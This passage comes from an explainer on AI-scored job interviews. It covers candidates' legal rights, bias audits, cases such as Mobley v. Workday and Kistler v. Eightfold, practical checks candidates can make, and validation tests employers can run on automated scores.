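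Suppose the transcription software had changed the graduate's "wasn't" to "was". The GDPR's right to correction should apply, because the transcript would no longer record what the graduate said. The employer would then find it hard to defend a score based on an answer the graduate never gave. If the transcript were accurate and the graduate just thought a 4 was too harsh, the right to correction would not help. The graduate could still contest the score if software had made the decision alone.

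Colorado's act makes almost the same distinction. Candidates will be able to correct inaccurate personal data, but the act doesn't require employers to correct opinions, predictions or scores.

A right is also less useful to candidates who can't enforce it themselves. In the EU, candidates can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and seek compensation. UK candidates have similar options, and since June 2026 organizations there have had to give people a way to complain to the organization directly, and to acknowledge complaints within 30 days. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new notice and review rights, and employers will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. EPIC criticizes the Colorado act for giving individuals no way to hold companies accountable in court.

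Discrimination law also protects candidates, and it doesn't depend on these rights. Illinois prohibits AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect. California's civil rights regulations apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems, including computer-based tests of skill, and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend themselves by saying that software made the decision. Mills reports that the state's human rights commission may consider whether an employer tested for bias, but testing doesn't guarantee the employer protection.

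An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on adverse impact alone. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves, but they need evidence about how a whole group fared, which few rejected candidates have.

### What a New York bias audit computes

Before using a covered tool, a New York employer must have an independent auditor check it for bias, and the audit can't be more than a year old. The employer must publish a summary. The main figure in it is the impact ratio:

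impact ratio = a group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

If the tool selects people, the rate is the share of the group it selects. If it scores them, the rate is the share of the group that scores above the overall median.

Suppose 240 men and 160 women finish an AI interview. The figures are invented.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 132 of 240 (55%) | 64 of 160 (40%) | 0.40 ÷ 0.55 = 0.73 |
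| Cleared the cut score | 60 of 240 (25%) | 36 of 160 (22.5%) | 0.225 ÷ 0.25 = 0.90 |

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. By that standard, only the first row would be a warning sign, although both rows describe the same interviews. New York sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.73 has complied with the audit requirement and can keep using the tool, though it may face a discrimination claim.

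The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, such as Black women, but not age or disability. It can also combine data from several employers that use the same product, and the combined ratio can be close to 1 even if the product favors men at one company and women at another. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research that found tools can pass an audit on their overall figures and still systematically screen out some racial groups.

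Even a perfect audit can't show whether a particular candidate's score was right. If two women's scores were accidentally swapped, one of them might lose a job to the other, but every figure in the table would stay the same. A transcription error that pushed one woman below the median would lower the women's rate by only about 0.6 percentage points. Software that scored everyone at random would tend to have impact ratios close to 1, which is a very good audit result, but it would be useless for choosing people.

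### What reviews of compliance found

Official reviews suggest that candidates shouldn't assume employers follow these rules. New York State's comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the published bias audits, as Mills reports.

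The city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about these tools in that time. It had checked 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

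Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found that only 18 had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted a notice. Candidates could therefore seldom find an audit to read. The figures don't show how many employers broke the law, however. Many of the others may have broken no rule, because the law lets employers judge for themselves whether their tools are covered.

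The UK Information Commissioner's Office audited several providers of AI recruitment tools and published the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from details such as their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. These companies had volunteered to be audited, so the practices of those that didn't volunteer may be worse.

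### Mobley v. Workday: can applicants sue the vendor?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes of applying. The case is about software that screens applications, not AI interviews, but it could decide whether candidates can sue interview vendors as well as employers.

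US discrimination law mainly covers employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley could pursue the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly given it part of their traditional role of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she allowed people over 40 to join an age discrimination claim on a preliminary basis, and more than 15,000 have joined.

A third ruling, on June 22, 2026, let applicants outside California pursue claims under the state's discrimination law over jobs elsewhere. Workday had argued that the law didn't protect them, but Judge Lin let the claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Other vendors based in California could face the same argument. Sellers reports that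 the judge also kept a claim that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability, and dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

These rulings decide only which allegations can go forward, not whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

The next step is a hearing on March 9, 2027. The plaintiffs want to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to split the age claim into individual cases. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject, and that each employer chooses which features to switch on. Workday also says applicants reported the same results,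 rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

To belong to the age claim against Workday, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the disputed features. Workday says there is no evidence that this happened to the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Without notice of which software was in use, applicants could hardly have collected that evidence when they applied.

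### Kistler v. Eightfold: is an AI score a consumer report?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law from 1970, gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them. An employer that plans to reject someone because of such a report must first give them a copy and a summary of their rights, and the person can then dispute errors. If the law covers AI scores, US candidates already have some of the rights that Europeans get from the GDPR, and can use them without proving discrimination.

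Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik made that argument when they sued Eightfold AI, which sells recruiting software, in California in January 2026. According to ZwillGen, they say Eightfold gives each applicant a "Match Score" that employers use to rank candidates. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that they also allege Eightfold labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications. They say Eightfold did this without the required disclosures and gave them no way to correct mistakes.

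Eightfold denies the allegations. In April 2026, after the case had moved to federal court, it asked the court to dismiss it. Eightfold argued that it makes software that employers use internally and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). News coverage in late November still described the claims as allegations.

The federal consumer finance regulator took a position close to the plaintiffs' in 2024 but withdrew that guidance in 2025, so the court will have to interpret the law without it. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the case for calling software's output a consumer report gets stronger as the software moves from organizing facts to judging a person's qualities. On that view, an AI evaluator's score of 3 for communication looks more like a consumer report than a list of the test cases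 a candidate's program passed does.

Interview vendors would have a defense that may not be open to Eightfold. The law excludes reports based only on the reporting company's own dealings with the person, and a vendor could argue that its report is based only on its own interview with the candidate. Even if the plaintiffs win, candidates might not get to see every score, because the law lets a reporting agency leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file it gives to someone who requests it. A candidate would have a better chance of seeing the score in the copy of the report that the employer must provide before rejecting them.

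Vendors face a large financial risk. Damages run from $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, and National Law Review reports that Eightfold's database covers a billion profiles.

### The complaint against HireVue and Intuit

A third dispute does involve an interview. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They represent D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit and applied for a promotion.

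According to the complaint, D.K. had to take an automated video interview on HireVue's platform to be considered for a promotion at Intuit. She asked for human captioning, and Intuit refused. She didn't get the promotion and received feedback that she should practice "active listening". She alleges that the process discriminated against her based on her disability and race, in part because speech recognition works less well for Deaf speakers.

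Both companies deny the claims, and HireVue says Intuit didn't use its AI scoring in that interview. If so, the case is about captions and a recorded interview, not an AI evaluator. The complaint asks the agencies to investigate and is not a lawsuit. The federal agency must keep its investigations confidential, so outsiders have little information beyond the accusations and denials.

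## What can a candidate check in practice?

Candidates who kept the task and their program can check part of a coding test's result themselves by running the program again on new inputs. In the earlier worked example, the candidate could give the task 2 program an empty list and see it fail, or time the task 3 program on 100,000 numbers.

Most checks start with a question to the employer. Candidates cannot rerun an AI interview themselves, because the vendor or the employer controls the scoring software and usually holds the transcript too. HireVue refers candidates who want to challenge a score to the hiring company, which can then ask HireVue for details.

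| Question | Best check on an AI interview | Best check on a coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI score it? | The consent screen or privacy notice, then a written question | None needed: software runs the program |
| Is the record right? | Compare the transcript with the recording | Compare the submitted program with a saved copy |
| What did it measure? | The feedback report or the employer's answer | Read the task |
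| What was the score? | A copy of the scores, if the employer provides one | Estimate it with homemade test cases |
| What were the rank and cut score? | The employer's word | The employer's word |
| Why did the candidate fail? | A reason that points to a passage in the transcript | An input that makes the program fail |
| Did a person look? | Who looked, and what they opened | The same, though scoring needs no reviewer |

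### Did AI score the interview?

Candidates can look for mention of AI scoring in the invitation, the employer's privacy notice and any screen shown before the first question. HireVue says that candidates see a consent statement before every AI-scored assessment, explaining where the product uses AI and how it evaluates answers. The absence of such a screen is weaker evidence that AI isn't scoring the interview, since employers can turn off HireVue's transparency screen.

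Feedback doesn't reliably show whether AI scored an interview. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) describes an email that D.K., the Deaf Intuit employee, received six weeks after her rejection, with advice on improving her "application and interview approach". Its generic wording and return address led her to believe that HireVue's software had produced it. HireVue says Intuit didn't use AI scoring in that interview. A candidate who has only the email can't tell which account is right.

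Candidates can get a more useful answer by asking a precise question in writing, such as "Did software produce a score, ranking or summary of my interview, and who saw it?" If the question is vaguer, an employer can truthfully reply that AI doesn't make its hiring decisions, even if software scored the interview. A "no" is less reliable than a "yes" because the recruiter may not know how the employer set up the product.

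### Is the transcript right?

Candidates are best placed to check the accuracy of the transcript, because they know what they said. They need the transcript and preferably the recording, and vendors often keep both. The hiring platform Mercor lists video, audio and an AI transcript among the data it collects. Interviewer.AI's *Privacy Policy* calls the transcript the "primary input" to its evaluation models and links to a self-service portal for candidates. According to micro1's *Candidate rights*, candidates can ask through the employer for access to their data and for corrections to an inaccurate transcript.

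Small words, numbers and the names of technologies deserve the most attention in a transcript. Candidates with an accent have more reason to check it. In a statement marked 2022, HireVue reported that its transcription service had an error rate of 12% for Canadian speakers and 22% for speakers from China. HireVue's newer AI interviewer uses another transcription service, ElevenLabs, so its error rates may differ.

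The candidate should ask for the exact version that the AI evaluator scored, since a later, cleaned-up one can hide its errors.

### What did the software score, and what was the result?

Candidates who write down the questions can sometimes work out which competencies they were scored on. HireVue explains that each competency score in its assessments generally comes from one question, except communication, which depends on the whole interview. Matching questions to competencies is harder with an AI interviewer, whose follow-up questions may cover several competencies. Some scores may also be unrelated to competencies, such as micro1's proctoring score.

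A feedback report may not reveal the score. In HireVue's 2022 sample report, successful and unsuccessful candidates get the same template. The wording for each competency depends on whether the candidate scored low, average or high, but it is always positive and doesn't say which, so someone could score badly on communication without realizing it. This is still more than HireVue used to offer, according to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, which says candidates had no access to their scores.

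Candidates who want to see their score usually have to request a copy of their data. Amanda Lamont, a recruitment specialist in Europe, did this after six hours of interviews and a case study ended without feedback. She obtained her interview scorecards, emails and internal notes, according to PPC Land's *GDPR SAR exposed why a candidate with a panel yes got rejected*. Her interviewers appear to have been people, so her case shows how much an employer may release but not what an AI interview vendor would send.

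D.K. asked Intuit for her personnel file under Colorado law on October 31, 2024, and had received only "minimal" documents by the time she filed her complaint in March 2025. Published accounts of candidates getting an AI evaluator's score through an access request are hard to find.

If a candidate receives a score, it is probably the one the recruiter saw, but a second run of the system might have produced a different one. To interpret it, the candidate also needs to know the scale, whether the number is a percentile, and whether anyone changed it. micro1 says employers may choose to explain a human reviewer's adjustment if asked.

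### Where did the candidate rank?

A candidate's rank is the hardest result to check because it depends on other applicants' scores, which are private. It can change even if the candidate's answers and the scoring method stay the same. HireVue describes its assessment score as a percentile comparing each candidate with everyone else who applied for the position.

Suppose the graduate does better than 300 of 400 applicants, or 75%, which is in the top tier of HireVue's 2022 scheme. Then another 200 people apply, and 150 of them do better than the graduate. The graduate is now ahead of 350 out of 600, or 58%, and drops to the middle tier even though their answers haven't changed.

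HireVue says employers set all thresholds and pass/fail criteria, so a candidate can't look up a standard passing score for the product.

The usual answer is a polite sentence. Intuit told D.K. that it had "decided to move forward with other candidates." A more useful request is for figures that don't identify anyone:

- how many people finished the interview
- how many of them scored higher
- the lowest score that advanced
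- whether the cut score changed during the campaign.

An employer may refuse to provide these figures. Even if it agrees, the candidate can check only whether they are consistent with each other. If the employer says that the graduate scored 70 and the cut score was 75, the graduate can't check whether someone who scored 68 got through. Coding tests have the same problem, but candidates can at least estimate their own score well.

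### Why did the employer say no?

Many rejected candidates never get a reason. *Want a job?* (O'Brien, 2021) describes Dana Anthony, who interviewed for a part-time job at Target and got a rejection email the next day without knowing why.

Others get a description of the technology. Estée Lauder made three make-up artists redundant after HireVue interviews, and one of them, Lizzie, appealed. According to Cosmetics Business, she told a BBC documentary that the reply had "more or less, copy and pasted the same sentence" about algorithms, AI and 15,000 data points. Irwin Mitchell's *Computer says no* (2022) reports that the company said AI accounted for only 1% of its decision and people did the rest. If so, even a perfect account of the algorithm would have explained almost nothing, and the women needed to know the reasons behind the human part of the decision. They sued and received an out-of-court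 settlement.

A good reason for a rejection points to something the candidate can find in the transcript. The candidate could check "You didn't say how you ruled out the cache" in a minute, but couldn't check "Other candidates showed stronger problem solving" at all. A coding test can improve on both by providing an input on which the candidate's program gives the wrong answer every time.

### Did a person look?

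Vendors often say that a person makes the final decision. micro1 goes further and says that a human reviews every decision and that AI alone never rejects anyone. But that reviewer may not look at the candidate's answers, since recruiters usually didn't open micro1's recordings and transcripts, according to Aka and colleagues. Candidates who suspect an error, bias or a technical problem can ask micro1 for a manual re-evaluation.

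The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement. More than 30 employers voluntarily described their hiring processes for the report, which covers March 2025 to January 2026. The ICO also told employers that do involve people to do so consistently for every candidate at the same stage.

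The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) advises people to ask how an automated decision was made, give their side and request a human review.

A reviewer may still defer to the software. According to a help page for recruiters who disagree with a HireVue score, the model "is better at predicting than human evaluators". A candidate can therefore ask who reviewed the interview and when, whether they opened the recording or transcript, and whether they could change the score. A specific reply, such as "On Tuesday a recruiter played your answer about the crash", is more convincing than "our team carefully considered your application", though the candidate still has to trust the employer's account.

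### What happened when outsiders repeated the same application?

A candidate normally gets one interview and one score. Outsiders can learn more by opening an employer account, inventing a job and applying repeatedly. The group Privacy International did this in January and February 2026 with free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The resulting report, *Humanless Resources* (July 2026), mostly covers CV screening but includes a smaller test of AI interviews.

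Two staff members applied for old Privacy International vacancies, one for a legal officer and one for a technologist. They created ten identical listings for each job and submitted the same CV to all ten. Then they repeated the test with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job ad and their real work history.

| What they submitted | Platform and job | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same human-written CV | Talenteria, legal officer | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 |
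| Same human-written CV | Talenteria, technologist | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 |
| Same human-written CV | Manatal, technologist | 28% for eight of ten, different for two |
| Same ChatGPT CV | Talenteria, technologist | 4.57 out of 10, except for one 4.4 |
| Same ChatGPT CV | Manatal, technologist | As low as 55% and as high as 78% |
| Same scripted interview answers | Talenteria, legal officer | 4.9 to 6.0 out of 10 |

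The interview result comes from 16 sessions across the two jobs. The staff members gave the same scripted answers to two main questions. The AI interviewer also made up follow-up questions, which varied. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that they answered those with "That's a great question, I'll have to get back to you on that."

The conversations therefore weren't identical, and the transcripts may have differed too, so the 1.1-point gap can't be attributed to the AI evaluator alone. The gap is still a fair measure of what candidates face, because they are interviewed and scored by the whole system, including its choice of follow-up questions. With a passing score of 5.5, the same prepared answers would have passed in some sessions and failed in others.

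In some sessions, the AI interviewer stayed silent until the candidate prompted it, or asked the same question twice in a row. When a question was repeated, Privacy International couldn't tell which answer counted toward the score.

A candidate who knew their score and the cut score couldn't always have predicted the result. The investigators told Talenteria to reject CVs that scored below 6. All the technologist applications scored below 6, but only two went into the reject folder. Both had scored 2.83, as had others that weren't put there. Three legal officer applications weren't placed in any category, two with scores below 6 and one with a 7.

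The platforms' written explanations were sometimes specific. One Talenteria summary listed the legal officer's relevant experience as less than three years, when a higher score required seven. The candidate could check that claim, but nothing showed how it led to a score of 7 out of 10. When the investigators added knowledge of a United Nations language to Manatal's criteria, a legal officer's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CVs named no language qualifications. The investigators found nothing on either company's website about how candidates could challenge a score.

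Both platforms rated the ChatGPT CVs higher than the human-written ones, even though ChatGPT had left placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" where qualifications belonged. Talenteria (2026) replied that it doesn't deliberately favor AI-written CVs, but that one tailored to the job ad may look like a better match because it contains more of the ad's terms.

Talenteria accepted that AI scores can vary somewhat and said that qualified people can also weigh the same CV differently. It said it had since replaced OpenAI's GPT-4-generation models with GPT-5 models, changed its scoring criteria and let recruiters override the CV match score. It didn't mention an override for the interview score. Manatal didn't respond.

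The exact figures may be out of date because Talenteria releases a new version about once a month. Some customers can also choose their own OpenAI model, so a candidate who hears that Talenteria scored them doesn't know which model was used.

### What did journalists find in 2021?

Earlier products failed much cruder tests. For MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, journalists advertised a fake office job through two interview companies, Curious Thing and MyInterview. One of the journalists, Hilke Schellmann, then applied for the job.

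Schellmann first did a normal phone interview in English with Curious Thing's software and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then took the interview again, answered every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics, and scored 6 out of 9 for English. She got another 6 in a third interview, also in German, so the error was repeatable.

MyInterview rated the same German reading a 73% match for the job, which put Schellmann in the top half of the applicants. It transcribed the German as English nonsense, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up." A recruiter would have seen the problem in the transcript but not in the match score.

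Curious Thing's chief technology officer, Han Xu, said nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result "extremely valuable". A psychologist working with MyInterview said the algorithm had inferred personality traits from Schellmann's voice, not her words. Fred Oswald, an organizational psychologist at Rice University, objected that intonation isn't a reliable sign of personality.

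That February, the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk had tested Retorio's video-analysis software. Glasses and different backgrounds, including one with a bookshelf, changed its assessment of the candidate, as Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports. Retorio's managing director, Christoph Hohenberger, said he didn't know the details of the test and that the software was an assisting tool, not an automatic filter.

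Several vendors have since stopped analyzing faces or voices and score only the transcript. This removes the faults that MyInterview's psychologist and the Retorio test revealed, but it makes an inaccurate transcript more harmful. HireVue's check for too little speech typically flags answers with fewer than five recognized words, so it might not have caught Schellmann's German, which was transcribed as dozens of English words. A current language model would probably detect that the transcript made no sense, but the 2021 tests can't show whether a particular product would act on that.

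### Before, during and after the interview

Before the interview, the candidate can save the job ad, the invitation and the privacy notice, and ask whether AI will conduct the interview, score it or both. The distinction matters when opting out, because candidates who refuse HireVue's AI scoring still complete the same recorded interview.

A candidate who wants a human interviewer has to ask the employer, ideally several days before the deadline. A short message is enough: "I would like to do this interview with a person. If that isn't possible, please tell me what alternatives you offer and extend my deadline while we arrange one." Some employers will refuse. D.K. was afraid that asking to skip the HireVue interview would hurt her chances of promotion.

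Candidates who need an accommodation for a disability should say so and name the change they need, such as more time, human captioning or written questions. HireVue's standard "Request Accommodations" button relaxes the time limits and removes timed games, but candidates must contact the employer about anything else. D.K.'s invitation gave an address for technical support but none for accommodations. Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in the software, but the option was missing when she started the interview, and she had to rely on Chrome's less accurate captions. ASE's *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants* reports that Intuit says it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. Candidates should get the arrangement confirmed in writing and, if possible, try it before the first scored question.

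During the interview, it helps to write down the questions, the main points of each answer and the time of any fault. If the AI interviewer repeats a question, the candidate should give the full answer again, since either answer might count. If promised captions or extra time are missing and the software allows the candidate to stop, it is better to stop and email the employer than to finish and complain after a rejection.

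**After.** The candidate should report technical faults the same day, before anyone has seen a score. After a rejection, one message can cover most of the checks:

"Please send me the recording, the transcript that the software scored, all scores and rankings, any written reasons or summaries, and any reviewer's notes. Please also tell me the product and version, the competencies and their weights, the cut score when you made the decision, and whether a person opened the recording or transcript before then."

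In the EU and the UK, the message should call this a data access request. Elsewhere, the employer may have no duty to answer most of it, but the candidate can still ask. If the transcript is wrong, the candidate should quote the error, give the time in the recording and ask the employer to correct it and score the answer again. If the transcript is right but the reason given doesn't match it, the candidate can ask for a human review and point to the relevant passage.

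It is best for candidates to request their data early, because it may be deleted. micro1 keeps candidate data only for the length of the employer's contract, or for less time on request. HireVue recommends keeping it for two years but lets the employer decide. Candidates who also want their data deleted should make that request last, because they may need the recording to prove what they said.

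## What can an employer check about the ranking?

An employer can test a ranking much more thoroughly than a candidate can, because it has everyone's transcripts and scores and later sees how well its new hires do the job. It often doesn't know the vendor's prompt, the formula that combines the scores or the version of the model in use, but it can still send answers through the software and study the scores. Legally required bias audits don't replace these tests, because the audits compare groups and don't show whether any individual's score is right.

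### Score the same transcripts again

An employer whose recruiter reads only the 30 highest-scoring reports out of 400 could score all 400 transcripts ten more times and count how many of the original 30 make the top 30 each time. If the average is 24, six places on the list depend on which run the employer happened to use. The recruiter could then read far enough down the list, perhaps to 50th place, that the candidates left out rarely reach the top 30 in any run. If there isn't time for that, Rubin and Grissom suggest having people rescore the answers whose scores vary most between runs.

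A vendor's reliability figure may measure how consistently applicants answer rather than how consistently the model scores. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, reports an average correlation of 0.72 between the scores HireVue's trained models gave applicants in two interviews on the same competency, about six weeks apart on average. These models always give an identical transcript the same score, so the 0.72 reflects how much people's answers changed between interviews. It doesn't show whether a language model prompted to score answers would give the same answer the same score each time.

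### Change an answer and predict the new score

Rewording an answer without changing its content should leave the score about the same. To check this, an employer could take 30 real answers, have someone rewrite each in a more hesitant or more concise style, and have a second person confirm that the content is the same. The employer would then score each version ten times and compare the averages. If an answer's average normally moves by 0.1 points from one set of ten runs to the next, and rewording moves it by 0.5, the wording is affecting the score.

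Before blaming the model, an employer can check whether its own instructions lower the scores of candidates who hedge. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* used a scoring prompt that included clarity as well as relevance and depth, so part of the penalty for hedging may have come from the prompt. An employer that cares about clear speech can score it as a separate competency, so that unclear speech doesn't also lower the score for problem solving.

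Changing the content should change the score. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests this on resumes. The researchers made 14 edited versions of each resume by changing the evidence for particular qualifications. They had four language models evaluate all 210 resumes, including the originals, 20 times each. They decided in advance that a resume with every required qualification should at least make the shortlist.

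The same method works for interview answers. Under the fictional graduate's rubric, the answer about the crash earns a 4. Without the sentence that rules out the memory, it should get a 3, and with the cache test added, it should get a 5. The employer makes several dozen edits like these, writes down the score the rubric requires for each, and counts how often the software gives that score. If the edits are clear-cut, the software should nearly always match. If a score moves in the wrong direction, someone should find out why before the software ranks real people.

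The set should also include answers that should fail, such as one in the wrong language or one that never addresses the question. These test answers should go under a separate test job so that an invented candidate doesn't take a real person's place on a shortlist.

### Have two trained people score a blind sample

An employer can have two people who know the job score about 100 randomly chosen interviews with the same rubric, without seeing the software's scores or each other's. They should work from the recordings so that transcription errors show up as disagreements with the software. This test can follow Highhouse and Brooks's advice, cited in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026), to break the judgment into parts, agree on standards beforehand and combine independent ratings.

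The test gives three correlations, one between the two people and one between the software and each of them. If all three are around 0.7, the software agrees with trained people about as well as they agree with each other. If the two people agree at 0.7 but the software agrees with each of them at only 0.4, the software isn't ready to rank candidates. If the two people agree at only 0.3, the rubric is probably too vague, and the employer needs to fix that first.

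Published correlations between automated scores and human ratings give an employer some idea of what to expect. Liff and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.66 for HireVue's scores. *Developing and validating automated scoring for an audio constructed response simulation* reports 0.66 to 0.74 for 3,174 recent hires at a large technology company, who had recorded spoken answers in a job simulation.

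Rubin and Grissom suggest that a much smaller sample might be enough. For their interview question, human scores for 6% to 26% of the answers, or about 6 to 24 people, gave an agreement figure within 10% of the full result. But they averaged 50 random samples of each size, and an employer would have only one sample. If the true correlation is 0.70, a single sample of 20 answers could easily give a figure anywhere from 0.37 to 0.87. With 100 answers, the range is about 0.58 to 0.79.

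The employer can also check whether the software measures separate competencies. In Liff and colleagues' data, HireVue's communication score correlated more strongly with its scores for other competencies (0.74 on average) than with trained people's ratings of communication. High scores for both communication and teamwork may therefore reflect much the same evidence.

### Compare the scores with job performance

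To learn whether high scorers do better work, an employer can save the interview scores, wait six months and ask supervisors who haven't seen the scores to rate each new hire. Liff and colleagues compared interview scores with job performance for 1,124 people at five employers. At one, existing call center staff took the interview, and the researchers compared their scores with customer satisfaction ratings. At another, supervisors rated maintenance workers on a three-point scale after three months. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 and averaged 0.24, which means the scores explained about 6% of the variation in performance.

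An employer with recordings of past interviews can check the ranking right away. *Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes setting aside some of those interviews, having a language model score them and comparing the scores with how the interviewees performed on the job. Zhao and Wei add that a new tool should be tested against a strong existing method, such as a structured interview or a work sample. An employer that already uses a good coding test needs to know how much the interview score improves on that test's predictions.

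These comparisons leave out rejected candidates, because nobody knows how well they would have done. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) calls this the selective labels problem, and more data from the same source won't solve it. Looking only at people who were hired also makes a useful score look weaker than it is, which is why researchers corrected the figures in older studies of interviews.

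Suppose that 400 people apply and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the employer could hire all of them, the correlation between score and performance would be 0.40. In practice, it hires only the highest scorers, whose scores are close together. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the correlation among the people hired is:

correlation among hires = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

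Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of the hires' scores divided by that of all applicants.

| Whom the employer hires | Standard deviation of their scores | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.0 | 0.40 |
| Top half | 6.0 | 0.25 |
| Top quarter | 4.9 | 0.21 |
| Top tenth | 4.1 | 0.18 |

The score is equally good in every row. An employer that hired the top tenth and found a correlation of 0.18 might wrongly conclude that its interviews were nearly useless. It would also have only 40 people to study, so the true correlation among such hires could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.47.

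Running the formula backward turns 0.18 into about 0.40, but this correction is disputed. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of research on the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test, notes that corrections raised some of the test's correlations from 0.24 to 0.38 and from 0.25 to 0.50. It argues that a test with poor predictions for the people studied will probably predict poorly for applicants too, and that the corrected figures may make it look more useful for decisions than it is. The correction also assumes that scores relate to performance in the same way among rejected applicants, whose performance nobody has observed. An employer cutting 400 applicants to 40 needs an estimate for the whole group, but the uncorrected figure is a better guide for choosing among ten similar finalists.

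The formula also assumes that the employer hired by score alone. If the employer also used a final interview, the data can be more seriously misleading. In this simplified example, people with a high AI score do work that is one point better, and people with a good final interview do work that is two points better. The employer rejects only those who did badly on both.

| AI score | Final interview | Candidates | Job performance (0 to 3) | Hired? |
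|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | 100 | 3 | Yes |
| High | Poor | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| Low | Good | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| Low | Poor | 100 | 0 | No |

Among all 400 candidates, those with high AI scores would average 2 and those with low scores 1. Among the 300 hired, both groups average 2, so the AI score appears worthless. The low scorers who were hired all had good final interviews, which hides the difference.

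### Interview some low scorers anyway

An employer can learn about the people it would normally reject by interviewing some of them. It could pick 20 people at random from the 370 candidates whose reports the recruiter never reads, and send them to the final interview along with the 30 top scorers. The interviewers shouldn't know who is in which group.

Suppose that 12 of the 30 high scorers (40%) and 2 of the 20 low scorers (10%) pass. The ranking is useful, since high scorers pass four times as often. But if 10% of all 370 low scorers would have passed, the ranking placed 37 suitable people among the low scorers, about three times as many as the 12 it placed among the high scorers. With only 20 low scorers interviewed, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 117, so the employer should combine results from several hiring campaigns. If low scorers keep passing about as often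 as high scorers, the employer might as well choose whom to interview by lottery.

Low scorers who pass should have the same chance of a job as anyone else. This is fair to them and gives the employer records of how people with low scores perform on the job.

### Repeat the tests after an update

The employer should keep its test transcripts, the edited answers and the human scores, and use them to test each new version before that version scores real candidates. The simplest check is to count how many test candidates cross the cut score in either direction. If 3 out of 100 cross it between two runs of the old version, and 15 cross it between the old version and the new one, the update has changed who passes.

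An employer has reason to repeat the tests when either the model or the prompt changes. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* found that models can disagree sharply about one answer. In the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, Stockdale, Hickman and Liu (2026) published validity research and best-practice recommendations for scoring employment interviews with language models. According to Alsayed, they studied how the choice of model, the prompt and the design of the evaluation affect scores. Good results for a model with one prompt may therefore not apply to the same model with another.

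The employer already has performance data for some of the people it interviewed, so it can have the new version score their old transcripts instead of waiting another six months for new data.

### Should the software leave doubtful cases to a person?

An AI evaluator can leave a decision open, and Alsayed's November 2026 study tested rules for when it should. The final round used 216 invented answers about software engineering, customer support and operations.

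The plain method scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria. It advanced candidates who averaged at least 3, rejected those who averaged 1.5 or less, and deferred the rest. The alternative sorted the evidence on each criterion into positive, negative or insufficient. Alsayed then added two safeguards. One checked that the quoted evidence appeared in the answer, and the other required the same decision on three differently worded versions of the answer.

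| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that disagreed with the reference | Answers deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scoring | 154 (71.30%) | 3 (1.95%) | 62 |
| Sorting the evidence | 200 (92.59%) | 9 (4.50%) | 16 |
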